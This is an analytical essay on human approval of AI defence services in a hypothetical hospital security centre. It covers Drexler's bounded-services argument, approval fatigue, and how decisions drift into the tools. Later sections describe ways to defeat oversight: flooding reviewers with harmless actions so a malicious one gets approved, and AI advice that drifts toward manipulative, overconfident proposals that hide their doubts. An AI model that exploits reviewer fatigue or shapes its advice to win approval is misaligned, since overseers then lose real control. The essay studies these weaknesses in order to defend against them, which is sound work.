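# Human approval and the drift of decisions into AI defence tools

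## What a bounded defensive service is and what human approval is for

Organisations that defend their computer networks with AI often divide the work among several components, give each a limited job, and require a person to approve any step that could do damage. This is supposed to make the system safe, because no single component can do much and an accountable person decides what happens.

For example, four AI services guard the network of a hypothetical hospital. One detects anomalies, one investigates them, one proposes a response and one carries it out. A duty analyst must approve before the services isolate any machine (cut it off from the network).

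Each of the four is a bounded service, an AI component that does a defined task with limited tools, resources and time, and then stops. For example, the investigation service can read logs and device records but cannot alter them, and it has ten minutes per case. The proposal to build advanced AI generally in this way is called comprehensive AI services. The analyst belongs to the hospital's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and handles security alerts.

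### Alerts, triage and containment

An alert is a notice from a monitoring tool that some activity matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern, such as a radiology workstation sending out a lot of data at three in the morning. Triage means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or needs action. Containment is action to stop an intrusion. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) list blocking an internet address, isolating a device and revoking access among the steps that software in a security operations centre (SOC) can already automate. If a hospital's SOC fails to contain an intruder, the intruder can move from the workstation to the patient records. If the SOC isolates the workstation unnecessarily, it may interrupt a doctor who is reading an emergency scan.

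Most alerts are harmless, more because attacks are rare than because detectors are badly built. UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* give an example in which 1% of traffic consists of attacks and the detector correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of innocent connections. Out of 10,000 connections, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so 990 of its 1,080 alarms, about 92%, are false. When the share of attacks in the traffic, called the base rate, is low, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits such a system's performance.

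In a working SOC, true attacks can make up a far smaller share of alerts than in the lecture example. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a single SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. A later survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), reports their result as roughly 0.01% of daily alerts linked to true attacks. A tool can also raise a harmless alert without making an error, as when a rule fires as written on an outdated scanner that the hospital knows about and has decided to keep. Mohsin and colleagues cite false-positive shares of up to 80%, 90% and 99% in different parts of one article, a spread that probably reflects loose definitions as much as real differences between SOCs.

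Alert volume is the other part of the problem. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts it at upwards of 3,000 alerts a day for an enterprise, with nearly half of them uninvestigated in many organisations. If the hospital receives 3,000 a day and the 0.01% figure holds there, an alert from a true attack arrives about once every three days, among some 10,000 others. At one minute per alert, a day's alerts take fifty hours to read, more than two analysts could manage working round the clock. The duty analyst cannot read them all, so something has to select which ones the analyst sees.

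### The five parts of a defensive decision

"The analyst decides" sounds like one act. It is easier to see what the analyst controls if the decision comes apart into five.

| Part | What it is | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Picking out an event as worth a look | The detection service flags the radiology upload |
| Integration | Assembling scattered evidence into one account of what is happening | The investigation service connects the upload with a contractor's login and a newly installed program |
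| Initiative | Being the one who first proposes what to investigate or do | The proposing service recommends isolating the workstation |
| Approval | Giving or refusing permission | The duty analyst presses a button |
| Execution | Carrying the action out | The execution service cuts the workstation off |

The hospital's rule gives the analyst formal authority over approval but nothing else in the table. The analyst can refuse to isolate the radiology workstation, but cannot approve or refuse a response to an intrusion that the detection service never flagged, and will seldom weigh an option that the proposing service left out. The analyst is free to open the logs and start an independent investigation, but nothing in the arrangement prompts this and the queue discourages it.

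The earlier stages also constrain the later ones. Ndichu and colleagues describe alert screening as a pipeline in which filtering shapes the queue, prioritisation changes what reaches the stage that links alerts, and the linked alerts feed the summaries that analysts read. Yet designers tend to treat the early stages as safe to automate fully. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of where security work needs people, Ghanem (2026) lets machines enrich, de-duplicate and rank alerts at his highest level of autonomy, on the grounds that ranking takes no action on the network. But he rightly asks for an audit of "ranking drift", since analysts may never see an alert at the bottom of a list they don't finish.

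Even the part the analyst controls is difficult to judge. The request on the screen reads "isolate RAD-14", but whether that is a good idea depends on the login, the program and the upload, which the request doesn't mention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act for a user, describes the general problem. It argues that people have long approved software permissions they could not fully evaluate, and that with agents, the information needed to judge an action may also lie outside the action. The analyst is therefore judging the investigation service's account of events, unless there is time to rebuild that account from the logs.

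In a SOC without such services, the separation hardly arises. Mohsin and colleagues describe the usual staffing in three tiers: Tier 1 analysts monitor and triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and contain, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that the tools missed. A Tier 2 analyst who isolates a machine has normally spent some time finding out why it needs isolating, and doing that integration gives the analyst the knowledge to decide well. In the hospital, the services now do the integration, and the analyst still gives the approval that used to follow the analyst's own work.

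### What approval adds

Why keep a person at that point at all? One reason is that the analyst may know things that no log contains, for instance that radiology moved its backups to a new supplier that evening. Another is that a second check catches errors, provided it fails in different places from the first. Ghanem borrows a formula for this from the study of software reliability. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the machine makes an error in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the checker would miss such an error there. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

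$$P_{\text{esc}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

where $E$ is the average over all situations and the covariance measures how far the two tend to fail together.

In an invented example, the proposing service is wrong in 5% of cases and the analyst would miss 20% of such errors. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of cases slip through. Suppose instead that all the service's errors fall in the hardest fifth of cases, where it is wrong a quarter of the time, and that the analyst would miss 80% of errors in that fifth and 5% elsewhere. Averaged across all cases, the rates are still 5% and 20%, but 4% of cases now slip through. The analyst catches only a fifth of the service's errors instead of four-fifths, though neither has become less accurate overall. Ghanem also hypothesises that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and nearly every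 approval screen shows the verdict first. Earlier experiments support this hypothesis indirectly, but he reports no experiment of his own.

Approval also serves accountability, since someone must answer for the workstation. But accountability does not by itself require a person to approve the action on each machine. Ghanem argues that once other independent checks are in place, people are left with authority over what the system is meant to do, responsibility for its results and the power to halt it. A hospital could assign all three to a named person who does not approve individual isolations.

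### In, on and out of the loop

The hospital has a human in the loop, which means nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) matches these arrangements to the time available. It assigns approval to separate decisions that are far apart in time, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision to cases where a human decision may come too late.

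Ghanem would decide action by action whether a person must approve. In one of his cases, if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore a production machine, the service may isolate it under supervision and within limits that a person set beforehand. Otherwise, a person should approve each isolation. So the radiology workstation and the server behind the infusion pumps might fall under different rules in the same hospital. Ghanem also requires the approver to see the evidence and the uncertainty, and to form a judgement before seeing the service's recommendation. A screen that shows "isolate, high confidence" above the button does not meet this requirement, although most people would call it a human in the loop.

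Some frameworks build in a movement between these arrangements. Mohsin and colleagues score a service's autonomy between 0 and 1 as

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk, $T$ the analysts' trust in the AI, and the two $\lambda$ are weights. Human involvement is simply $1 - A$. Take a complex and risky isolation, with $C = 0.8$, $R = 0.9$ and both weights at one half. At a trust of 0.2 autonomy comes to 0.32, which is Level 1 on their five-level scale from 0 to 4. At a trust of 0.9 it comes to about 0.92, which is Level 4, the top. The machine is as critical as before and the task no simpler. Trust has done all the work, and at $T = 1$ the formula gives full autonomy whatever the risk. The framework means trust to rest on explanation, track record and low uncertainty, so this is no defect if trust is accurate. It does make the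 accuracy of trust carry a great deal.

### Four ways for attention to fail

Writers on oversight use several overlapping terms for what goes wrong with the person, and the remedies differ enough to keep them apart.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two errors: missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and following the system when it is wrong. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Automation bias can occur without tiredness, even on the first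 alert of a shift.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds broad agreement that complacency involves a person overseeing an automated system, checking it less than they should, and performing worse as a result. Complacency is more likely with reliable systems. An analyst who has stopped looking at the detection service's status page because it has been fine for months will not see that the feed from the pharmacy stopped on Tuesday. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians using decision-support software are least likely to catch errors when they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

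Alert fatigue comes from having too many alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define it as occurring when any of these measures exceeds what a site can tolerate: the share of alerts nobody investigates, the false positive rate, or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A tired analyst might write a rule that silences every alert from the radiology subnet, including any that would reveal an intruder.

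Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes from answering many routine approval requests. The best-documented example comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and ask their user before risky steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's own agent accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, so they evidently do not approve everything. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are safe. An experiment by the company provides stronger evidence. It replaced one prompt in a session with a plainly dangerous command, and paid testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers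 were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement for the prompts, but the decline within sessions is what approval fatigue would produce.

The dangerous command in that experiment was a seeded error, a known wrong recommendation inserted to test whether the reviewer catches it. Seeded errors are the most direct way to detect rubber-stamping, which is approving without a review that could have led to refusal. Attackers may also cause reviewer fatigue on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to get past them with harmless-looking summaries.

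In the hospital, good filtering relieves alert fatigue by leaving the analyst a short list of well-argued proposals, but complacency grows when nearly all of them are correct.

### Who is steering

De facto goal-directedness is the steering of outcomes toward an end in practice, regardless of who holds formal authority. It is a property of the whole arrangement, including the people. Whether a tool that steers outcomes in this sense has goals of its own is a separate question that needs different tests.

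One way to find out where decisions are made is to change one part of the system and watch the results. Suppose the hospital replaced the analyst for a month with a script that always approves, and the same machines went offline at the same times. The analyst's approval would then have made no difference to that month's outcomes. Suppose instead that the hospital replaced the proposing service with a product that prefers disabling accounts to isolating machines. The disruption would affect different departments in different ways, and those differences would trace back to the product's settings and the people who chose them.

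An analyst who approved every proposal because every proposal was right might still have stopped a bad one, but we can only find out by seeing how the analyst responds to a bad proposal, either a real one or one planted as a test. The power to refuse can also influence what the service proposes, if engineers tune it to avoid proposals that analysts have rejected before. Even so, the question of who is steering the defence if the analyst approves whatever the services propose is now specific enough to investigate with evidence.

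One view is that limits on task, tools and time keep the services bounded, so the people who assemble and authorise them stay in control. A rival view is that as people rely on the tools, they leave more of the noticing, integrating and initiating to them, until human approval is a formality and the tools determine what gets done. Others accept that people cannot review decisions at this pace, and would openly delegate containment under limits that accountable people set beforehand.

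## The case that bounded services stay bounded

The fullest argument that limits on task, tools and time keep people in control is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report on advanced AI in general. Drexler opposed imagining advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. He proposed comprehensive AI services instead, a growing collection of systems that each perform some task and together can perform almost any task, including building new services. Some of these systems will be agents, in that they plan and act toward a goal, but they will be products that people can order or do without. Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, takes the core idea to be that we should forecast where AI is going from how researchers develop it today, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point.

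Drexler's standard example is translation. A system that translates a chemistry textbook does better if it knows chemistry, and an ideal one might know more about the world than any person does. Each job still ends once the system has turned one text into another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk with the same title as his report, Drexler describes services in general as doing something that someone supposedly wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources. The hospital's investigation service, with its ten minutes per case, fits this description.

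On this view, the goals belong to people and institutions. Drexler is more concerned with what people might choose to do with AI systems than with what the systems themselves might choose to do, a problem he considers relatively tractable.

### The argument in five premises

Drexler was not writing about security operations centres. Applied to one, his argument has five premises:

1. Defending a network divides into tasks that each have a definite scope, a budget and an end.
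2. Engineers can build a component for each task that is unable to do anything else.
3. Pursuing wider or longer-term ends would not help such a component do its task.
4. Joining the components together does not produce a further agent that plans for the whole.
5. People go on assembling the findings into one account and choosing the direction.

If all five hold, people steer the defence, however capable the components become.

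The premise about wider ends addresses a well-known worry in AI safety, that a system will try to stay switched on and gather resources because both help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that this reasoning applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A service that has ten minutes to investigate one alert does worse if it uses three of them to secure more computing power. He adds that stronger optimisation limits a system's behaviour more tightly, provided that designers penalise resource use and side effects. He compares a strongly optimised system to a race car, which cannot carry a load of passengers.

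He is more cautious about what happens when services interact. He argues that a set of providers with separate tasks need not behave like a single agent, but says that avoiding agent-like behaviour there needs further study. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Growing trust in the tools most directly threatens the last premise, that people go on assembling the findings and choosing the direction. The other four concern how engineers divide the work and build the parts, which an analyst's confidence does not change. Drexler does not expect people to keep assembling the findings. He supposes that AI systems may be better at combining information and will therefore find better options for people to choose from. In the hospital, the investigation service already assembles the evidence, so the argument there depends entirely on people choosing the direction.

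### Limits by construction

The argument is at its strongest on what a component can do. A limit holds by construction when something outside the component blocks every action beyond it. In the hospital, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | How the hospital enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | The log database rejects any change from the investigation service's account | A mistaken account of what the logs contain |
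| Fixed function list | The execution service accepts two commands, isolate and restore, and only for listed machines | Isolating the wrong machine on the list |
| Time budget | The scheduler ends each investigation after ten minutes | A hasty conclusion |
| Separate proposing and acting | The proposing service has no credentials for the network equipment | A persuasive but bad proposal |
| Expiring permission | Each approval covers one machine and lapses after fifteen minutes | Another request a minute later |

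None of these checks depends on the analyst's opinion of the service. Even if the analyst comes to believe every account that the investigation service writes, the database still rejects any attempt to alter a log, and the scheduler still ends the case at ten minutes. In the autonomy formula of Mohsin and colleagues, by contrast, more trust by itself increases autonomy. An administrator who trusts the service may later widen its permissions, but that takes a deliberate change by someone with the authority to make it.

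Limits of this sort also cap the damage if human approval fails completely. If a hospital's duty analyst approved every request unread, the services could take every listed workstation offline, which would be serious. But they could not isolate the server that supports the infusion pumps if the hospital had left it off the list. Unlike human approval, which weakens after fifty prompts, this protection doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

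Drexler adds limits on information. A component cannot pass on what it does not have, however it encodes its messages, so a proposing service that never receives patient records cannot leak them to the execution service. Engineers can enforce these limits without understanding how either component works. They can also monitor each component's requests. In his example, a system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, and a request about neurotoxins might trigger a warning. An investigation service that suddenly requested payroll records would stand out in the same way.

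Designers can also restrict memory. Drexler points out that AI systems can perform a task without learning from it, so a released version can stay fixed and start each case afresh. He does not apply this point to reliance, but a service that carries nothing over from earlier cases cannot learn that the night analyst approves anything with the word "ransomware" in it. The supplier can still learn this if it collects experience from many hospitals and uses it to train the next version. Drexler expects such pooled learning to be common because it spreads the cost of each correction over many users.

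### Assigned scope and enforced scope

A component's assigned scope is what it is instructed to do, and its enforced scope is what the surrounding system allows it to do. If the investigation service is instructed to read only radiology logs but its account can read every log in the hospital, its assigned scope is one department's logs and its enforced scope is the whole hospital's. An engineer can test for such a gap by having the service attempt something outside its instructions and checking whether it fails.

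AI agents left their assigned scope in tests during 2026, so an instruction alone should not count as a limit. The argument that trust cannot change what a component does therefore holds only where scope is enforced. If a hospital wrote "do not isolate clinical servers" into the execution service's instructions but left those servers reachable, it would be relying on the service to follow the instruction.

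The difference matters more now than it did in 2019. Drexler then expected systems to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks, just as a translation system cannot steer a vehicle. Large language models have weakened that expectation, because one general model can investigate an intrusion, write software and draft a convincing email. Drexler has since accepted that a single technology supplies many services. He still thinks the services model fits well, since developers specialise general models through further training and instructions. But he grants that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them.

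A hospital that builds its services on such a model can no longer assume that the investigation service is incapable of planning an attack, so it has to rely on permissions, which engineers can still enforce. The premise that a component can do only its own task therefore holds in a narrower sense. The component may be able to work out how to do something else, but it lacks the permissions to do it.

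Enforcement can fail too. An administrator may mistype the list of machines, or an attacker may exploit a flaw in the software that checks it. Drexler notes that practical operating systems can already offer mathematically provable security guarantees. Such a proof shows that the software meets its specification, but not that the hospital put the right machines on the list.

### When the output is advice

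A read-only service can't isolate anything itself, but it can write an account that leads the analyst to approve an isolation. Permissions limit the service's direct effects, but its indirect effects depend on how readily people believe it, so trust still matters despite everything in the table.

Drexler deals with part of this problem, the risk that a service will learn to manipulate the person it advises. His solution depends on what designers optimise the advice for. Let $p(a)$ be the chance that the analyst accepts advice $a$, $V(a)$ the value of the outcome if the analyst accepts it, and $V_0$ the value if not. Designers who optimise for results overall are maximising

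$$p(a)\,V(a) + (1 - p(a))\,V_0$$

and one way to raise this is to raise $p(a)$, by making the advice harder to refuse. Drexler would have them maximise $V(a)$ alone, the value of the outcome given that the client accepts.

Suppose isolating the workstation is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. The analyst accepts a measured report 60% of the time and an alarming one 95% of the time. If the service is optimised for overall results, the measured report scores 6 and the alarming one 9.5, so the service learns to write alarming reports. Under Drexler's rule both reports score 10, so the alarming one has no advantage.

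The rule is sound within its scope, but someone has to adopt it. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over those that give good advice. A security supplier could unintentionally reintroduce $p(a)$ by training the next version on the proposals that analysts accepted. Analysts' refusals would then influence the service, as they should, but the service would also learn which wording gets a proposal approved.

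Advice can also mislead without being manipulative. An investigation service that mistakes a contractor's login for an intruder's will produce a clear and confident account of an attack that never happened. To catch errors like this, Drexler recommends using several proposers and critics with different histories, information and roles, partly to expose poor answers and partly because collusion to deceive people would be hard among diverse systems. The hospital could have a second supplier's service look for weaknesses in each proposal before the analyst sees it, although two products built on the same general model might well make the same errors.

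### Which decisions people would keep

Drexler expects competition to push people into letting machines make the decisions that machines make better, taking speed and quality together. He calls these decisions tactical, and his examples are missile defence, vehicle control and high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less agreement about what counts as success. He sees little pressure to hand these over, because a system that could make an excellent decision could equally well suggest excellent options to a person.

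Humans can also choose the strategy without slowing the response to an attack. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which still provides for an immediate counterstrike. He adds that senior people have a motive to keep making such choices, because they like to keep their authority. In the talk, he describes military leaders who do not want a system to guess their wishes. They would ask it for plans that trade off the effect on opposing forces against civilian deaths and international opinion, and then choose among them.

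In the hospital, isolating one radiology workstation at three in the morning is a tactical decision, while deciding which machines the services may ever isolate, and how much disruption to patient care is acceptable to stop a data theft, is strategic. Drexler's argument therefore supports the authority of the people who set the hospital's policy, but it gives no special reason for the duty analyst to keep the approval button. The argument would still hold if approval of single isolations became a formality or disappeared.

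Drexler's account of security follows the same pattern. His explanation of how a world with superintelligent systems could remain stable depends heavily on preparation. AI systems would play attacker and defender in simulated contests weighted in the attacker's favour, and people would deploy well-resourced defences before any real threat appeared. People would choose among strategic options at their own pace, while the defences could respond to events at machine speed. A hospital could do this on a small scale by staging intrusions against its services and setting the response rules in a daytime meeting. But Drexler assumes that defenders can prepare unopposed and with far greater resources than the attacker, and a hospital whose attackers already have access to capable AI cannot count on either condition.

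Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human oversight: participation, which takes place inside a process and may delay it; guidance, which sets objectives and assesses results; and monitoring, which watches for reasons to intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the fast process, so people can keep both without slowing it down. Drexler makes this claim only for basic AI research, which need not affect the outside world directly. He treats applications that do affect it as a different problem, and cutting off a hospital workstation is clearly such an application, so the claim can't be applied directly to moving the hospital's analyst from approving isolations to monitoring them.

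For applications, he argues instead that oversight is part of the job. Engineering designers need to find out what people want in order to make a useful product, so consulting them is no obstacle. Laws and institutional rules already require oversight of biomedical research. AI could make oversight easier by describing how each proposal would affect people and by predicting which proposals would concern them, so that they can focus their limited attention on those. The hospital's services could likewise consult the analyst only when they predicted that someone might object. This would shorten the queue considerably, but the hospital would then rely on a predictive model to identify what needs a person's attention.

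Critics doubted that people would stay in the loop for long. Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler over several months and, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), remained sceptical of many of its conclusions. He expects significant pressure to reduce human involvement for efficiency. Shah agreed with him about tactical decisions that need a quick response, and Drexler holds the same view. Another critic objected to treating people's choices about how to use AI as the main problem, because this invites developers to leave safety to somebody else. That critic would rather ask how to design systems of people and AI so that the total risk is low. This seems the better question for the hospital, because a service with sound permissions and an analyst with good judgement can still work badly together.

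Efficiency also involves more than speed. Even when a decision could wait a week, a hospital saves money if nobody spends an afternoon weighing options when the service's first choice is nearly always the best. Drexler's own account of a decision under time pressure is not reassuring. He imagines a person who scans a menu of "presumably excellent options" and makes "a quick, gut choice". The person keeps the final say, but the service wrote the menu, and nobody has checked whether the options are excellent.

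His main answer to such pressure is that handing over increasingly high-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, so sensible leaders will stop doing it. He adds the condition that people lack high confidence that AI systems will consistently choose as they would wish. A hospital board that has seen its services make good proposals for two years may well have that confidence, even if nobody has tested how the services behave in unfamiliar cases.

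## The case that reliance moves decisions into the tooling

The argument for drift begins with confidence like that board's. People who make this argument can accept that every permission in the hospital is enforced, so the investigation service never alters a log and no machine goes offline until the duty analyst approves. They claim that the decisions still move into the tools, through a series of changes that each look sensible.

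More alerts arrive than the analysts can read, so the hospital has a tool rank them and summarise the ones it passes on. Analysts now see each case as the tool describes it. The summary already calls the contractor's login suspicious and recommends isolation. Nearly every recommendation proves right, so agreeing becomes a habit. The hospital then starts to plan around how quickly analysts agree. It leaves an analyst's post vacant, promises the wards a response within fifteen minutes and adds a second site's machines to the same queue. Analysts can no longer check the logs for every case and still respond on time.

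Noticing moves to the tools first, followed by integration and initiative, while the analyst keeps approval throughout. Simple arithmetic supports the early steps. The later steps depend on how tired people and busy organisations behave, and the evidence on that is thinner.

### Sixty analyst-hours

Suppose the hospital's analysts have 60 hours between them to deal with a day's 3,000 alerts, and that a proper investigation takes 20 minutes. The hospital could spend its 60 hours in any of these ways:

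| How the hospital uses the time | Alerts a person looks at | Time for each | Alerts nobody looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything | 3,000 | 72 seconds | None |
| Analysts investigate properly until time runs out | 180 (6%) | 20 minutes | 2,820 |
| A tool closes most alerts and passes on the rest | 150 (5%) | 24 minutes | 2,850 |

In 72 seconds an analyst can read a summary but can't check it. Hiring would not close the gap, since properly investigating all 3,000 alerts would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 42 analysts on duty round the clock. If a looser filter passes on 600 alerts, analysts have six minutes for each, but the tool still closes the other 2,400. Depending on the filter's setting, the tool overloads the analysts, chooses what they see, or does some of both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for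 the Australian government, includes oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures it examines.

Even without the tool, the analysts would leave 2,820 alerts a day unread, and they would choose the other 180 by order of arrival or on a hunch. A decent filter almost certainly chooses better, so the hospital may well become safer as selection moves into the tool. The argument for drift is about who makes the decisions, so it can hold even if the decisions improve.

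Filtering also affects the evidence people have for trusting the tool. The analysts judge it by the 150 alerts it passes on and learn almost nothing about the other 2,850. If 0.01% of alerts come from true attacks, as at the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, the hospital receives about 110 such alerts a year. A tool that wrongly closed 2% of them would miss about two a year. If the analysts investigated 15 closed alerts a day at random, which would take five of their 60 hours, they would find a wrongly closed one about once in ninety years. They may still discover the error if the attack sets off other alerts or does noticeable damage. But the hospital board's two years of good proposals cover only the alerts that the tool passed on.

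With a strict filter, the analysts do have 24 minutes for each remaining case, which is enough to rebuild the service's account from the logs, so the caseload alone doesn't make approval a formality. But according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026), review loses much of its purpose unless the reviewer redoes the AI's work, and redoing it removes much of the reason for using AI. The piece does acknowledge that people still catch real errors in some settings. In a hospital under attack, though, time pressure makes reviewers less likely to redo the work.

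### How long an approval can take

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* gives earlier averages of 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024.

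CrowdStrike sells defence products, so it gains when customers fear fast intruders, and the figures come from its own cases. The average covers only incidents in which the company saw an intruder move between systems, as Expansión's *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA* (2026) points out. It therefore excludes intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine. The company did not attribute the 27-second case to AI.

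Later cases do involve AI, and one is close to the hospital's situation. According to CrowdStrike, an attacker used AI agents against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. In one network, defences blocked an agent's first attempt, and 29 seconds later the agent had switched to another route to the server that controls logins. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five credential hashes, which are scrambled passwords. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports the case and adds that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure. Some thefts don't require a move between machines. *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

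If an intruder takes the average 29 minutes and the alert fires at the moment of entry, the hospital has 19 minutes left once the investigation service has used its ten. An analyst who starts at once and takes the full 24 minutes approves containment five minutes too late. If the analyst instead reads the summary and approves within a minute, containment begins after 11 minutes. The hospital cannot slow the intruder down and has already automated the investigation, so the analyst's reading is the obvious thing to cut. A five-minute theft is over before the investigation finishes, so even immediate approval would come too late.

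These figures give defenders a reason to act quickly, but they don't prove that haste is necessary. Stopping an intruder who has already reached a second machine is still worthwhile if it happens before they reach a tenth. Two corporate security practitioners, Badlani and Bansal (2026), say in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* that defenders take minutes to hours to decide and act, but they offer no measurement of this. They also cite a finding that security teams manage an average of 10.9 separate consoles. A hospital that timed each stage might find that most of the delay comes from queues and switching between screens, and very little from thinking.

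AI also adds to the number of alerts. In August 2026 CrowdStrike reported that leads set off by AI agents had grown at 2.5 times the rate of those set off by people. Many of these agents belong to the organisation being defended. A CrowdStrike executive told Expansión that not all such leads are attacks, but they do trigger investigations. So a hospital that gives AI agents to its billing department may lengthen its own security queue and strengthen the case for a stricter filter.

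### From scrutiny to habit

Analysts may stop checking cases even when they have time to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged oversight of AI agents wears down the abilities it requires.

They start with how much work an approval takes. Someone overseeing an agent has to keep track of its goal, its plan and what it has already done, and then judge where the next step might lead. Current interfaces give little help with this, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both assumptions usually hold, which is why people keep making them. The equivalent shortcut for the hospital analyst is to treat the investigation service's summary as though it were the logs. With each case handled this way, the analyst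 also knows a little less about the network first-hand, and Mitchell and colleagues add that skills fade with disuse.

Their most distinctive claim is that training can feed this decline back into the tool. Developers often use people's reactions to improve a system, and may count an approval as a success. A tired analyst approves a weak proposal if it reads well, when a rested one might have held it back. Training on those approvals then favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which give the next analyst even less reason to stop and think.

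In an invented example, an AI tool writes proposals in two styles that are right equally often. One lists doubts and takes three minutes to read, while the other is a confident paragraph. Rested analysts approve 90% of both. Tired analysts on the night shift approve 98% of the confident proposals but only 85% of those with doubts, because they put the longer ones aside. If the supplier trains the next version on the night shift's approvals, the doubts disappear from the proposals, although nobody at the supplier or the hospital wanted that. Drexler warned against rewarding advice for being accepted. Mitchell and colleagues add that acceptance becomes a worse measure of quality as reviewers get tired.

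They call the loop potential and do not document a system that has gone through the whole cycle. They cite evidence for parts of it, such as a finding that users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them. The loop also requires the supplier to train on approvals, and it would break if the supplier trained on the results of later audits instead.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a running plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. These are good reasons to expect slow adaptation, but only observation can show whether analysts adapt to a particular tool.

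Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts fatigue into a model. A guard, which is software that screens a coding agent's proposed actions, either lets an action run or escalates it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on $\ell$, the number of reviews so far:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, $s$ is the reliability lost with each review beyond it, and $r_{\min}$ is the minimum reliability. Turan sets $s$ at 0.02 and $r_{\min}$ at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

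Turan applied the model to 125 labelled actions, chosen to include many difficult ones, which a mix of fixed rules and a language model had scored for risk. If the guard escalates too little, it lets dangerous actions run. If it escalates too much, the tired reviewer approves them. The safest setting lies between the two:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions getting through at that setting | Dangerous actions getting through if the guard escalates everything |
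|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the chance stays at zero until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions. An intruder in the hospital could try this by setting off a few dozen trivial alerts before starting on the patient records.

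No human reviewer took part in any of this. Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the exact percentages should carry little weight. The model also has no term for rest, so a simulated reviewer never recovers. The paper's measure of disagreement about which actions are risky comes from a language model playing three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Agreement among all three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

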